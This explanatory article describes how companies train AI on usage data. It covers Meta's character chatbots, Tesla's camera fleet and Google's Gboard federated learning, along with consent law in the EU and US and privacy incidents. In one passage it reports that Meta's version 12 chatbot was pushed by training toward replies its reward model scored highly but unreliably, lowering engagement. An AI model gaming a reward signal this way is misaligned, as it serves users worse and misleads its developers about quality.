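# Training AI on data from its users: how the loop works and what consent it rests on

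## How a product in use becomes a source of training data

Companies that run AI products often train the next version on records of how people use the current one. Chat assistants store conversations, cars store video from their cameras, and search engines log which links people click. The company trains a new model on this data and releases it, and people's use of the new model produces more data. Engineers call this loop a data engine or data flywheel. A model here is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples well.

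Usage data is anything a product records while customers use it, such as text, video, clicks, corrections and ratings. Much of it is personal, so training on it raises legal as well as engineering questions. European and American law give the people in the records quite different kinds of say in how it is used.

### The steps of the data engine

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a pancake recipe for her sister Ana, who has coeliac disease and cannot eat gluten. The chatbot suggests spelt flour. Spelt is a kind of wheat, so she presses the thumbs-down button and types that Ana can't eat it. The chatbot gives her a new recipe that uses buckwheat flour, and she thanks it and closes the window.

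The deployed model made a mistake that perhaps nobody at the company had thought to test for. The company's servers now hold a record of the question, both recipes, the correction and the thumbs-down.

Selecting what to use from such records takes more work. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. There is too much daily traffic to use all of it. Filters first remove unsafe material and details that identify someone. Software then turns each remaining text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops texts whose numbers are close together, so that thousands of near-identical greetings do not crowd out the rest. Finally, the mix is adjusted so that opening exchanges make up at least 10% of the sample and no single character supplies more than 3%. In the pancake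 example, the filter for identifying details ought to catch Ana's name, but her illness is harder to remove because the correction makes no sense without it.

Next, somebody has to decide what the model should learn from the conversation. Ana's sister was right about spelt, but another user could insist just as firmly that spelt is safe, and the log would look much the same. Meta therefore pays annotators to answer set questions about a response, rank two alternatives, or rewrite a poor one. An annotator who knew some baking would rank the buckwheat recipe above the spelt one.

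Annotators cannot judge every answer a model might give, so the company trains a second model, a reward model, to imitate their judgements with a score. For a conversation x with a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₀, Meta's reward model learns by making this quantity small:

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here r is the score, and σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first response is better. The penalty is about 0.13 if the reward model scores buckwheat two points above spelt, and about 2.13 if it scores spelt two points above buckwheat, in which case training shifts the scores towards the right order.

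The company can then train the chatbot itself in more than one way. Meta has the chatbot write several replies to a real user's message. If the highest-scoring reply clears a threshold, Meta adds it to a set of examples that the next model is trained to imitate. Meta also uses reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the chatbot's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

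Before releasing a new model, Nie and colleagues evaluate it on conversations kept apart from the training data and then run an A/B test. The test typically gives the new model to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and compares the two groups over a week. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch raised engagement, which is roughly how regularly and how much people used the characters. The exception was version 12, which lowered engagement among active users by 2.9%. The reward model had scored it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Training had pushed the chatbot toward responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably. The team now treats it as a warning when the reward model scores a new version higher on more than 65% of prompts. Engagement is also only one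 possible measure, and a company that tested a recipe assistant only in this way would learn whether people chat with it more but nothing about how it handles gluten.

If the new model passes, it replaces the old one. The next person who asks for coeliac-safe pancakes gets a buckwheat recipe, and the servers record that conversation too, which starts the loop again.

Robots can go through the same cycle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives an example in which a human operator takes over when a robot fails to open a drawer. The developers then retrain the robot's control program on the operator's demonstration of how to recover. They accept the new program only after comparing it with an unchanged copy of the old one on drawers not used in training, both at the site of the failure and elsewhere.

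### What the records contain

Usage data comes in three kinds. The first is content, which includes what people put into the product to get something done, such as a question about pancakes, an uploaded file, a voice command or video of a road, and what the product returns. Content shows what people want, but not whether the result was good.

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down. Its meaning is fairly clear, but it depends on people bothering to give it. Implicit feedback is a judgement the company infers from behaviour, such as accepting a suggestion, clicking a link or taking over the steering wheel. Users produce it constantly without effort, but it is easy to misread. One signal Meta tried was whether a user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, which the team took as a sign of satisfaction. By that measure, Ana's sister would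 have counted as satisfied with the spelt recipe because she replied at once, even though she was complaining about it.

Nie and colleagues found that signals from user behaviour were noisy even after extensive filtering. They used annotators' preferences as the main source of reward and user behaviour as a secondary one. They list five signals, including emoji reactions and written comments, but ended up relying on two, continuing the chat and the thumbs-up, to pick training examples.

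Companies also use these records for personalisation. The chatbot might store a note that this user's sister has coeliac disease and leave out wheat the next time the user asks for a cake recipe. This changes the answers one person gets without changing the model, whereas training a successor changes the product for all its users. ChatGPT has separate controls for the two. OpenAI, which makes it, says the setting for model improvement is under "Data controls" and the one for memory is under "Personalization".

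Personalisation is also easier for a user to undo than training. A user can delete a stored memory, but deleting a conversation does less once it has been used for training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that even then the developer may keep benefiting from the data through models already trained on it. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* nonetheless treats personalisation as the more important issue, now that chatbot makers are exploring advertising.

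### Why companies want it

The most obvious reason for developers to train on user data is a shortage of other data. King and colleagues report that developers have already scraped about as much English text from the web as they can, and that more sites now block the crawlers that collect it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said that AI companies "may find that the readiest source of crude data are their own userbases", in a statement reprinted in The Trichordist's *@FTC to AI (and other) Companies* (2025).

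Usage data also contains information that the web lacks. A cookery site explains how to make pancakes, but it does not show how people phrase the question, what they leave out, or where a particular model goes wrong. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* lists "exposure to real-world problems and data" among the ways its models improve. For reinforcement learning, Meta's team looks for failures by picking user messages to which the current model gives low-scoring or very uneven replies.

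A company can pay to produce this kind of data itself. *Physical AI* cites one early study that logged more than 800,000 attempts by up to 14 robots to grasp objects. Customers supply attempts through ordinary use, under conditions that researchers would not think to set up.

A company stores its users' private conversations on its own servers, where competitors' crawlers cannot reach them. This gives rise to the idea of a data network effect, in which more users yield more data, and more data improves the product and so attracts still more users. The strength of the effect depends partly on how fast the gains from extra data shrink, which researchers often describe with a power law.

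### Consent in Europe and notice in the United States

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) lets a company process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, only if it has one of six legal grounds, such as consent. A company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person agreed. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain the conditions for consent.

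Consent must be freely given, so people must be able to refuse without being worse off. The board gives the example of a photo-editing app that will not run unless users share their location for advertising. Their consent is invalid because photo editing requires neither location data nor advertising, and the availability of competing apps does not change that. A chatbot can also answer a question without training on it, so by the same reasoning a chatbot company that relied on consent would have to serve people who refuse training just as well as those who accept.

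Consent must be specific, and a company must get it separately for each purpose. EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026), a short summary of the rules, gives "improving user experience" as an example of a purpose too vague for valid consent. If the purpose changes, the company has to ask again. For example, a cable network that collected data on viewing habits to recommend films needs new consent before it lets advertisers use that data.

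Consent must also be informed. The company must tell people who is asking, what data it will use and for what purpose, and that they can change their minds. It must do so in plain language and separately from its general terms and conditions. Consent must be unambiguous too, so people have to do something to give it. Silence, a pre-ticked box or continued use of the service does not qualify.

People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. A festival that takes consent with one click on its ticket page but accepts withdrawals only by telephone during office hours breaks this rule. After a withdrawal, the company must stop using the data and delete them unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. Its earlier use of the data remains lawful, which leaves open what should happen to a model that has already learned from them.

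Under these rules, consent is always opt-in, meaning the company may use the data only if the person says yes. The EDPB states that opt-out boxes, which let the company use the data unless the person says no, do not produce valid consent. A company that wants an opt-out system in Europe therefore needs a different legal ground, usually legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the company's interest outweighs the rights of the people concerned. In October 2026, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a ground for AI training, though the European Parliament is unlikely to settle its own position before February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

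The United States has no general federal privacy law. American practice rests on notice and choice, also known as notice and consent. A company publishes a privacy policy, and people who dislike it can avoid the product or opt out if the company allows it. The FTC can act against companies that break their stated policies. It has also warned, as the National Law Review reports, that quietly and retroactively amending a policy to allow AI training may be unfair or deceptive. This restrains companies from changing their policies in secret but does not require them to ask users for permission.

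To test how well the notices inform users, King and colleagues read 28 documents from six large US chatbot developers. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and they needed six documents to find out what OpenAI does. California's privacy act, the strongest state law, gives residents the right to know about, correct and delete their data and to stop its sale, but no general right to refuse training. Some of the six developers offered no way to opt out of training. *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), a guide from the EFF, a US digital rights group, argues that people should always have that option.

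OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and it uses any data they choose to share to evaluate models as well as train them. ChatGPT consumers have to opt out to keep their conversations out of training, and opting out applies only to new conversations.

A consent box or a settings switch does little for Ana because she is a bystander. The product captures her data through someone else's use of it, and nobody asked her. The GDPR defines consent as a person's agreement to the processing of data about them, so her sister's click doesn't count as Ana's consent. Chatbot memory makes such cases more common because it can store details about users' family members, as King and colleagues note.

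### Three questions

The nine cases, which range from cars and phone keyboards to search engines, raise the question of whether consent means anything when people do not read the notice, when data sharing is on by default, or when the data are about someone who never used the product. They also bear on whether a large user base gives a company a lasting advantage or whether rivals with fewer users can catch up by other means.

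User behaviour can be an ambiguous training signal. Someone may give a thumbs-up because a recipe is correct or because it is charming, and a user who doesn't correct an error may have approved of it or never noticed it. A company that collects millions of these signals a day can have people check only a small part of them, and the rest may still shape the next model.

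## Tesla's customer cars as data collectors

Tesla, the American electric car maker, builds cameras into its cars and trains its driving software on recordings from customers' journeys. It sells the software as Autopilot and, in a more capable version, as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the owner watches the road and stays ready to take over. Recordings from customers' cars are convenient for training because they often show whether the software's predictions were right. If the software predicts that the car in front will brake, the recording shows a second later whether it did and how the owner reacted. A chatbot company, by contrast, has to pay annotators to judge whether a recipe was any good.

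### From a customer's drive to the next model

*Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR '21* gives the example of a Tesla coming up behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The article, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, summarizes a 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI.

The loop begins in shadow mode, in which Tesla sends a new model to customers' cars to make predictions without controlling the steering or brakes. The new model receives the same camera images as the software in charge. Behind a truck carrying traffic lights, for example, it may mistakenly detect a row of lights hanging over the lane while the owner drives on at 60 miles an hour. NVIDIA, whose processors Tesla used for training, explained at the time that the car records such predictions and logs the mistakes.

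A car cannot send everything its cameras see, so Tesla installs triggers, which are conditions that mark a few seconds of driving as worth keeping. By 2021 its engineers had written 221 of them by hand. A trigger for trucks carrying traffic lights, for example, could fire whenever the model reports a light that stays the same distance ahead for ten seconds while the car is moving. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), the transcript of a conference talk by Ashok Elluswamy, the company's vice-president of AI, lists two more methods. Tesla uses small neural networks that each look for one kind of scene, and it continually compares the model's predictions with what then happens.

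When a trigger fires and the owner has agreed to share data, the car uploads a short clip. In 2021, human annotators then labelled the objects in each clip, using radar readings and correcting first attempts by large neural networks that were too slow to run in a car. Somebody would therefore have recorded that these traffic lights were cargo. Engineers also turned wrong predictions into tests for later models and adjusted the triggers to bring in more clips of the same kind. Then they retrained the model on the larger dataset and put it back into shadow mode.

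Karpathy's team repeated this loop seven times before first releasing a camera-only Autopilot. The final dataset held a million ten-second clips with six billion labelled objects. It took up 1.5 petabytes, or about 1.5 gigabytes per clip, but covered only 2,800 hours of driving.

Tesla used to split the work into separate parts for recognising objects and for planning, and engineers wrote explicit rules for weighing one manoeuvre against another. It has since moved to a single network, which Elluswamy describes as taking in camera video and putting out steering and acceleration. Each training example pairs camera video with what the driver did, so the driver provides the label. Owners, who used to supply mainly pictures of the road, now also supply examples of how to drive.

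Tesla's customer cars supply a great deal of driving data. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's figure of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, or roughly an hour a day for each car in a fleet of several million, so the figure probably counts everything the fleet drives. Tesla trains on a small part of this data. Elluswamy said that the company could never store all of it and that a random sample would be mostly "boring highway driving".

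Before release, Tesla tests a new model against a database of old failures. In one that Elluswamy showed, the earlier software had come close to a pedestrian, and the newer version moved over as soon as the pedestrian emerged from behind a car. Tesla reruns such scenes in a simulator, a neural network trained on fleet data to generate video for all eight cameras in response to the model's steering. Engineers can also alter a recorded scene, for instance to make another vehicle cut across the car's path. A model that passes can go out to customers as a software update, and the next candidate starts again in shadow mode.

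### What another hour of driving is worth

Dynamically Typed sums up Tesla's position as "no fleet, no go". The argument assumes that more driving data makes a better driver, and the power law of returns to data puts that relationship into a formula:

L = βx^(−c)

Here L is the model's error, x is the amount of data, β is a constant that sets the scale, and c is the exponent that sets how quickly the error falls. Multiplying the data by k multiplies the error by k^(−c), so a company that wants to cut the error by 5% needs 0.95^(−1/c) times as much data. That is about 1.7 times as much if c is 0.1 and 2.8 times if c is 0.05. Each further 5% cut takes the same multiple again. If c is 0.05, a company with 10,000 hours of driving would need about 28,000 hours for the first cut and 78,000 for the second.

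At NVIDIA, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, measured the curve by training a simple model on datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours. The model looked at camera images and predicted the car's path, and the error was the distance between the predicted position after three seconds and the place the human driver had actually reached. The exponent came out at about 0.4. In a pure power law, that would mean a 5% cut for only 14% more data. But the error fell towards a floor rather than towards zero. With the error at 16 hours set to 1, their curve is

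L = 1.358x^(−0.396) + 0.543

At 8,192 hours this gives about 0.581. More data can shrink only the first term, so it could remove no more than about 7% of the remaining error. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a further 1% cut would take 4,000 more hours, a 3% cut 29,000 and a 5% cut 273,000. Their earlier extrapolations had mostly been too optimistic, so the true numbers may be higher. But the error that more data can't remove depends on the model as well as the data. When they more than doubled the size of the part that processes images, the model reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours.

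Predicting a driver's path is also easier than driving. A car that drifts half a metre off course has to get back, and recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of how to do that. Naumann and colleagues let their models drive a simulated car on two quiet highway routes and measured how far it went before leaving the road. The distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre. Elluswamy also warns, from Tesla's experience, that a model can look excellent on recorded drives and still drive badly.

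Researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and two Chinese institutions ran a larger test, with 30,000 hours of driving and four million examples (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*). On recorded drives, performance followed a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.188. In simulation they found no power law, and scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly from somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found that a model trained by imitation improved in simulation until about 20,000 scenes and then levelled off.

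The largest of these studies, from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gives a more hopeful answer. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving, which Waymo rounds to 500,000. Its models predict where nearby road users will go from their positions and speeds, not from camera images. Error fell as a power law of the computing power used for training, again towards a floor. For the best result, data should grow as computing power to the power 0.44 and model size as computing power to the power 0.63, so ten times the computing power calls for 2.8 times the data and a model 4.3 times as large. Waymo's 0.44 is not comparable to NVIDIA's 0.4, because it describes how much data should grow with computing power, while NVIDIA's exponent describes how fast error falls.

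In Waymo's simulator, failures kept falling as training grew. The team counted a 30-second scene as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had in the same scene. Two of the three conditions therefore measure similarity to a human driver more than safety. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, the company's summary for general readers, concludes that more data and computing power can improve driving in the real world, but the study's driving tests were all in simulation. Differences between the tests may explain why Waymo's results disagree with NVIDIA's. Waymo enlarged the model along with the data and chose varied, difficult scenes, whereas NVIDIA's two routes mainly tested whether the car could stay in its lane.

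Which clips a company adds may matter more than how many. Zheng and colleagues changed the mix of their dataset while keeping it at two million examples. When they raised the number of examples of one rare manoeuvre, joining a main road from a side road, from 643 to 2,569, the error in that situation fell by 22.8%. At their average exponent of 0.188, cutting the error that much by collecting at random would take about six million more examples. NVIDIA's *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a method for choosing the mix. It sorts clips into groups, estimates from trial runs how fast each group improves the driving score, and keeps adding clips from the group expected to improve it most. A model trained this way matched one trained on the whole dataset with 42% fewer clips. Footage from Las Vegas stopped helping earlier than footage from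 Pittsburgh.

### Whether the largest fleet wins

Waymo has far fewer cars than Tesla, but it offered driverless rides to the public before Tesla did, in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2025, and in early 2026 Elluswamy said the Austin cars were running without a safety driver. Driverless service evidently does not require a huge fleet of customers' cars. The comparison does not isolate the effect of data, though, because Waymo's cars also use laser sensors, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras alone.

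Tesla's fleet drives about ten times as many hours in a day as Waymo's whole training set contains. Even if Tesla could train on all of them, its error would fall by only about a third under a power law with an exponent of 0.188. An error floor like the one NVIDIA found would make that gain smaller.

Rare events are a better argument for a large fleet. If something happens once in ten million miles, Waymo's training set, which covers 5.6 million miles, has a little less than an even chance of containing a case. Tesla's fleet would encounter it about five times a day, even if its cars averaged 12.5 miles an hour, as in Waymo's data. Elluswamy makes this point about near-collisions, which are hard to stage because the positions and speeds of all the vehicles have to be right.

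Tesla still needs a trigger that detects the event in the car of an owner who shares data. Rivals can also get such cases in other ways. Engineers can turn an ordinary scene into a dangerous one in simulation, as Tesla itself does, and Waymo can learn from the traffic around its cars. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of other road users and then tested them on the Waymo car. They found that ten miles of observing others was as useful as two to three miles of Waymo's own driving. All of these observations came from Waymo's cars, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

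Safety figures do not settle the question either, because Tesla's and Waymo's miles are not directly comparable. A Tesla owner can step in before a mistake becomes a crash, so the crash rate reflects the software and the owner together, while a driverless Waymo's reflects the company's system alone. Tesla owners choose when to use the software, and a highway mile usually involves fewer hazards than a mile of city traffic. The results also depend on which crashes are counted, such as all those that cause an injury or only those that set off an airbag, and on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. Tesla's driverless taxis are the closest match to Waymo's, but they have been running for much less time, and serious injuries are too rare for a short record to show much. Even a clear lead in safety would not prove a data network effect, and the history of Google Search is a more direct test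 of that.

### What owners agree to

Tesla promises in its *Customer Privacy Notice*, updated in February 2026, not to collect camera recordings for training unless the owner consents. Owners consent by switching on "Data Sharing" on the car's touchscreen, and can switch it off in the same place. The clips come from the external cameras and last up to 30 seconds. Tesla says they stay anonymous, with no link to the owner or the car. The driving features process camera images inside the car by default, so owners who refuse to share can still use those features. This comes closer to the European conditions for consent than the chatbot companies' default settings do, because the owner has to act, the purpose is fairly specific, and withdrawing is as easy as agreeing.

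In its list of legal grounds, however, Tesla justifies using camera data to improve its vehicles by legitimate interest, not consent. A European owner who reads both passages cannot easily tell which ground Tesla would rely on after a refusal. The switch also does not cover serious safety events, such as collisions, which the car records automatically. These recordings are linked to the car's identification number and may include the time and place. An owner who wants to stop all collection has to ask Tesla to disconnect the car, which Tesla warns may lead to "reduced functionality, serious damage, or inoperability". The company also reserves the right to pass data to another firm in a sale or an insolvency, as happened with chats at Character.AI.

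If the owner turns on a separate setting for sound, the car can send Tesla recordings of up to a minute, for purposes such as recognising sirens and voice commands. Tesla makes the owner responsible for confirming that the other occupants consent. Before giving a colleague a lift, the owner would have to explain that the car may record up to a minute of their conversation and send it to Tesla, and then respect a refusal. Few owners are likely to do this, and Tesla has no obvious way to check.

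Robotaxi passengers have less choice about data collection while the service is new. Tesla says in its *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* that it normally keeps the cabin camera and microphone off until it needs them. But for riders in the invitation-only early-access programme, it collects exterior video, cabin camera data and sound by default. The same applies to their guests, who may not have seen the notice.

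### What Tesla's staff saw

Owners who agree to share clips may not expect people to watch them. The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* carries a Reuters investigation from April 2023. Nine former employees told Reuters that staff had shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One described a video of a naked man approaching a car, and another described a video of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Workers added jokes to the images and posted them in group chats. Managers sometimes clamped down, but the sharing continued in private messages.

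Triggers that select unusual scenes also tend to capture private ones. Some of the most intrusive clips came from ordinary engineering work. Teslas on Autopilot were having trouble backing out of garages, so the company asked labellers to identify objects in videos from inside garages. The videos showed people's belongings, and workers shared images of some of the more distinctive items.

Seven former employees said that the program they used at work could show where a recording was made. If so, Tesla's promise of anonymity was weak, because a location at the end of someone's drive can identify the household even when the clip has no name attached. One former employee saw nothing wrong with sharing the images but called the location function a "massive invasion of privacy".

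Reuters had contacted more than 300 former employees, and over a dozen answered, all anonymously. It did not obtain any of the videos, and it could not establish how widespread the sharing was or whether it had stopped. Some said they had seen only legitimate sharing, such as a request for a colleague's help. But several people independently described the same program and messaging system, so the report is hard to dismiss as one person's grievance.

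Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. US senators Markey and Blumenthal (2023) then asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether executives had known about the sharing before the article came out, and for how long. The day after the report, a Model Y owner, Henry Yeh, filed a class action. Tesla (2023) responded with a motion calling the article "dubious" and "inaccurate". It argued that Yeh had offered no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings from his car. It also argued that recordings from the security feature he relied on stay in the vehicle. Tesla did not explain in the motion what, if anything, its staff had shared.

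The court did not rule on that question. *Tesla Privacy Lawsuit Sent to Arbitration* reports that the judge sent the dispute to a private arbitrator because Yeh had accepted an arbitration clause when he bought the car. Yeh had also sued on behalf of his one-year-old son, who was too young to agree to a contract. Law360's *Tesla Owner, Minor Son Ordered To Arbitrate Claims Over Vehicle Video Access* (2023) reports that the judge held the boy to his father's agreement, so he had to arbitrate too.

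### Pedestrians and other drivers

Pedestrians have no contract with Tesla, and a cyclist filmed in a shared clip has no say in what the car's owner chooses on the touchscreen. Yet the car also learns from these people, because it has to learn how other road users move. Waymo's finding that miles it observes others travel can replace some of its own shows that their behaviour is valuable as training data.

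Regulators have paid more attention to bystanders when the car is parked. In February 2023 the Dutch data protection authority finished an investigation of Sentry Mode, the feature in Yeh's case, which records suspicious activity around a parked car. Board member Katja Mur said passers-by "were filmed without knowing it" and that a car parked outside a window could record everything inside. The authority held the owners legally responsible for the recordings and did not fine Tesla, which had made changes such as pulsing the headlights to warn people. Tesla says it does not receive Sentry Mode footage, so the decision does not settle who is responsible for clips that do reach the company.

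Tesla also drives its own marked test cars, and it does address the people these cars film. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) says that Tesla relies on legitimate interest and that people may ask to see their data or object to its use. Tesla adds that these rights may be limited because it does not collect the data in a way that identifies individuals. A pedestrian who wants a clip deleted would first have to help Tesla find it. People who pass a customer's car know even less, because the car looks the same whether or not its owner shares data.

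### Learning from imperfect drivers

Tesla values its customers' driving partly because it contains judgements that engineers find hard to write as rules. Elluswamy gives the example of a puddle on a two-way road. Avoiding it means crossing into the oncoming lane, which drivers normally shouldn't do but is sensible if the road ahead is clearly empty. A network can learn this from people who steer around puddles, without being given a rule.

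It can pick up bad habits in the same way. Suppose that in 100 clips of a stop sign at an empty crossroads, 70 drivers roll through at five miles an hour and 30 stop completely. A model trained to predict a single speed with the smallest squared error will predict the average, 3.5 miles an hour. A model that learns how likely each action is, and takes the most likely one, will roll through every time. Many drivers would defend the rolling stop much as Elluswamy defends the puddle, on the grounds that they could see nobody was coming. The recordings don't show which of the two is good judgement and which is an offence.

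Shadow mode records when the new model and the owner disagree, but not which of them was right. If the model would have stopped at a stop sign and the owner rolled through, the model was right. If Tesla automatically treated the owner's action as the correct answer, it would train the model to roll through too. A takeover while the software is driving is just as ambiguous, because the owner may have prevented a crash or may have been in a hurry.

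Engineers can correct the mix before training, for example by reweighting the clips. If each full stop in the example counts ten times, stops make up 300 of 370 examples, and the model that takes the likeliest action now stops. The averaging model still creeps through at about one mile an hour. Removing the rolling clips would fix both models, and a trigger could find those clips easily, since the car's speed never reaches zero. Other faults, such as following too closely or accelerating towards a yellow light, have no clear boundary, so a strict filter would also throw out much useful driving.

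Waymo avoided part of the problem by choosing its drivers. To keep quality high, Baniodeh and colleagues trained only on drives by the company's safety drivers. Tesla cannot choose its customers, but it can choose which of their clips to use. It can also use poor driving to train its simulator. Elluswamy notes that the simulator can learn from any kind of driving, because it models what happens after an action, good or bad. The driving model can then practise in the simulator, where training can reward it for avoiding collisions instead of for imitating customers.

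More data alone does not seem to teach the rules of the road reliably. In the Li Auto study, scores for following the route improved smoothly, while scores for obeying traffic rules rose overall but unsteadily. Zheng and colleagues point out that their training never directly rewarded obeying a rule. The model had to infer rules from what drivers did, and it could easily infer the wrong one. For example, it might learn to brake when the car in front brakes, without learning that both cars should stop because the light is red.

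Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed some of the rolling stops Teslas have made. In early 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving software was designed to pass some all-way stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour when, among other conditions, no moving cars or pedestrians were nearby. Tesla removed this behaviour with a software update. If a network has instead learned to roll through stop signs from customers' driving, engineers have no such setting to switch off. They have to change the training data or add a rule, then check that the new model has not started stopping where it should keep going.

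## Phone keyboards that learn without sending the text

Tesla has to upload a clip before it can learn from it, and staff can then watch the clip. Google tried to avoid this with Gboard, its keyboard app for phones. Gboard suggests the next word and corrects typing errors, and its best training material is what people type, including messages meant for one other person. In 2017 Google introduced federated learning, in which the phones do the training and send back only changes to the model. Apple later developed a method for its AI features that relies on noisy votes from customers' phones. Both companies changed their approach in 2026. Google has begun to have phones upload encrypted text, and Apple asks customers whether it may train its main AI models on what they say to Siri, its voice assistant.

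### One round of training

A round begins when Google's server sends the current model to several thousand phones. Google tells Gboard users that a phone takes part only while it is charging, connected to Wi-Fi and not in use. Each phone trains its copy of the model on a stored record of its owner's typing, so that the model becomes more likely to suggest the word the owner typed next. That word serves as the correct answer, as a driver's actions do for Tesla, so Google needs no annotators. The phone then calculates how much each number in the model has changed and sends these differences to the server as its update.

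In the basic method, the server averages the updates and gives more weight to phones with more text:

Δ = (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here Δ_k is the update from phone k, and n_k is the number of training examples on that phone. Suppose three phones take part, and consider one number in the model, the score for "tomorrow" after the words "see you". The first phone has 100 examples, and its update raises the score by 0.4. The second has 300 and lowers it by 0.1, because its owner usually types "soon". The third has 600 and raises it by 0.2. The weighted average is (40 − 30 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.13, so the server raises the score by 0.13 and sends out the new model for the next round.

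Leaving the text on the phone does not by itself keep it secret. If a phone's update sharply raises the score of a rare surname, its owner has probably typed it. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) points out that a dishonest company could log the updates before averaging them. The finished model can also memorise rare text, such as a phone number.

To limit memorisation, Google restricts each phone's influence and then blurs the total, a procedure set out by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. Each phone first clips its update, which means shrinking it if its overall size ‖Δ‖ exceeds a limit C:

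Δ′ = Δ × min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

With a limit of 0.25, the first phone's 0.4 becomes 0.25, and the other two updates stay the same. The server also weights every phone equally, so that someone who types all day counts no more than anyone else. The updates now sum to 0.35 and average about 0.12.

Finally, the server adds random noise to the sum. Google typically sets the noise's standard deviation to seven times the clipping limit, or 1.75 here, which would hide the signal from three phones. But Google uses at least 6,500 phones in a round. If they raise the score by 0.12 on average, the sum is 780, and the noise barely affects it. A single phone can shift the sum by at most 0.25, so the noise hides one person's typing but not the patterns that thousands of people share.

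Secure aggregation deals with the other danger, that the company looks at individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say the first and second phones agree on 5, the first and third on 2, and the second and third on 7. The first phone then sends 0.25 + 5 + 2 = 7.25, the second sends −0.1 − 5 + 7 = 1.9, and the third sends 0.2 − 2 − 7 = −8.8. Each number is meaningless on its own, but they add up to 0.35, the sum of the original updates. Xu and colleagues used a protocol of this kind for only two of their models because it made training notably slower. For the others, users had to trust Google's server to handle individual updates as promised.

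### What epsilon and rho measure

Differential privacy puts a number on how much the noise hides. Imagine that Google trains a model twice, once with a particular phone and once without it. Because the noise is random, either run could produce many different models, some more likely than others. The training is differentially private if the two sets of probabilities are close. In the formula, M is the training procedure, D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one phone's data, and S is any set of possible models:

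P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and smaller values mean more privacy. Delta (δ), which Google sets at one in ten billion, is a small allowance for cases outside that limit.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Ana's sister's phone took part in training, and then studies the finished model. If ε is 1, the model can raise that estimate to 73% at most. If ε is 8.9, the maximum is 99.99%. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) nonetheless describes values around 10 as reasonable for machine learning and 1 as strong. It notes that attempts to extract data from such models suggest better privacy than the worst case, which may well be true, but an ε of 8.9 does not guarantee it.

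Google's researchers often use another measure, rho (ρ). It limits a kind of average of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, while ε limits the difference in nearly every case. Rho is convenient for training because its values can be added. If a company trains two models on the same phones at ρ = 0.4 each, the total is 0.8. Each extra round that a phone joins can therefore weaken the privacy guarantee, and Google limits how often a phone may take part.

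### The guarantees Google has deployed

Google's first production model with a formal differential privacy guarantee suggested words to people typing in Spanish. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, report that 6,500 phones took part in each of 2,000 training rounds over six days, and that a phone could join at most once every 24 hours. The guarantee was ρ = 0.81, which corresponds to ε = 8.9. The US Census Bureau used a weaker guarantee, ρ = 2.63, in 2020.

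An earlier technique relied on choosing phones at random, which Google could not do because phones are available only when their owners leave them charging. McMahan and Thakurta avoided the need for random selection by adding noise in one round and subtracting the same noise in a later one. Much of the noise cancels out over the course of training, but each intermediate model remains noisy.

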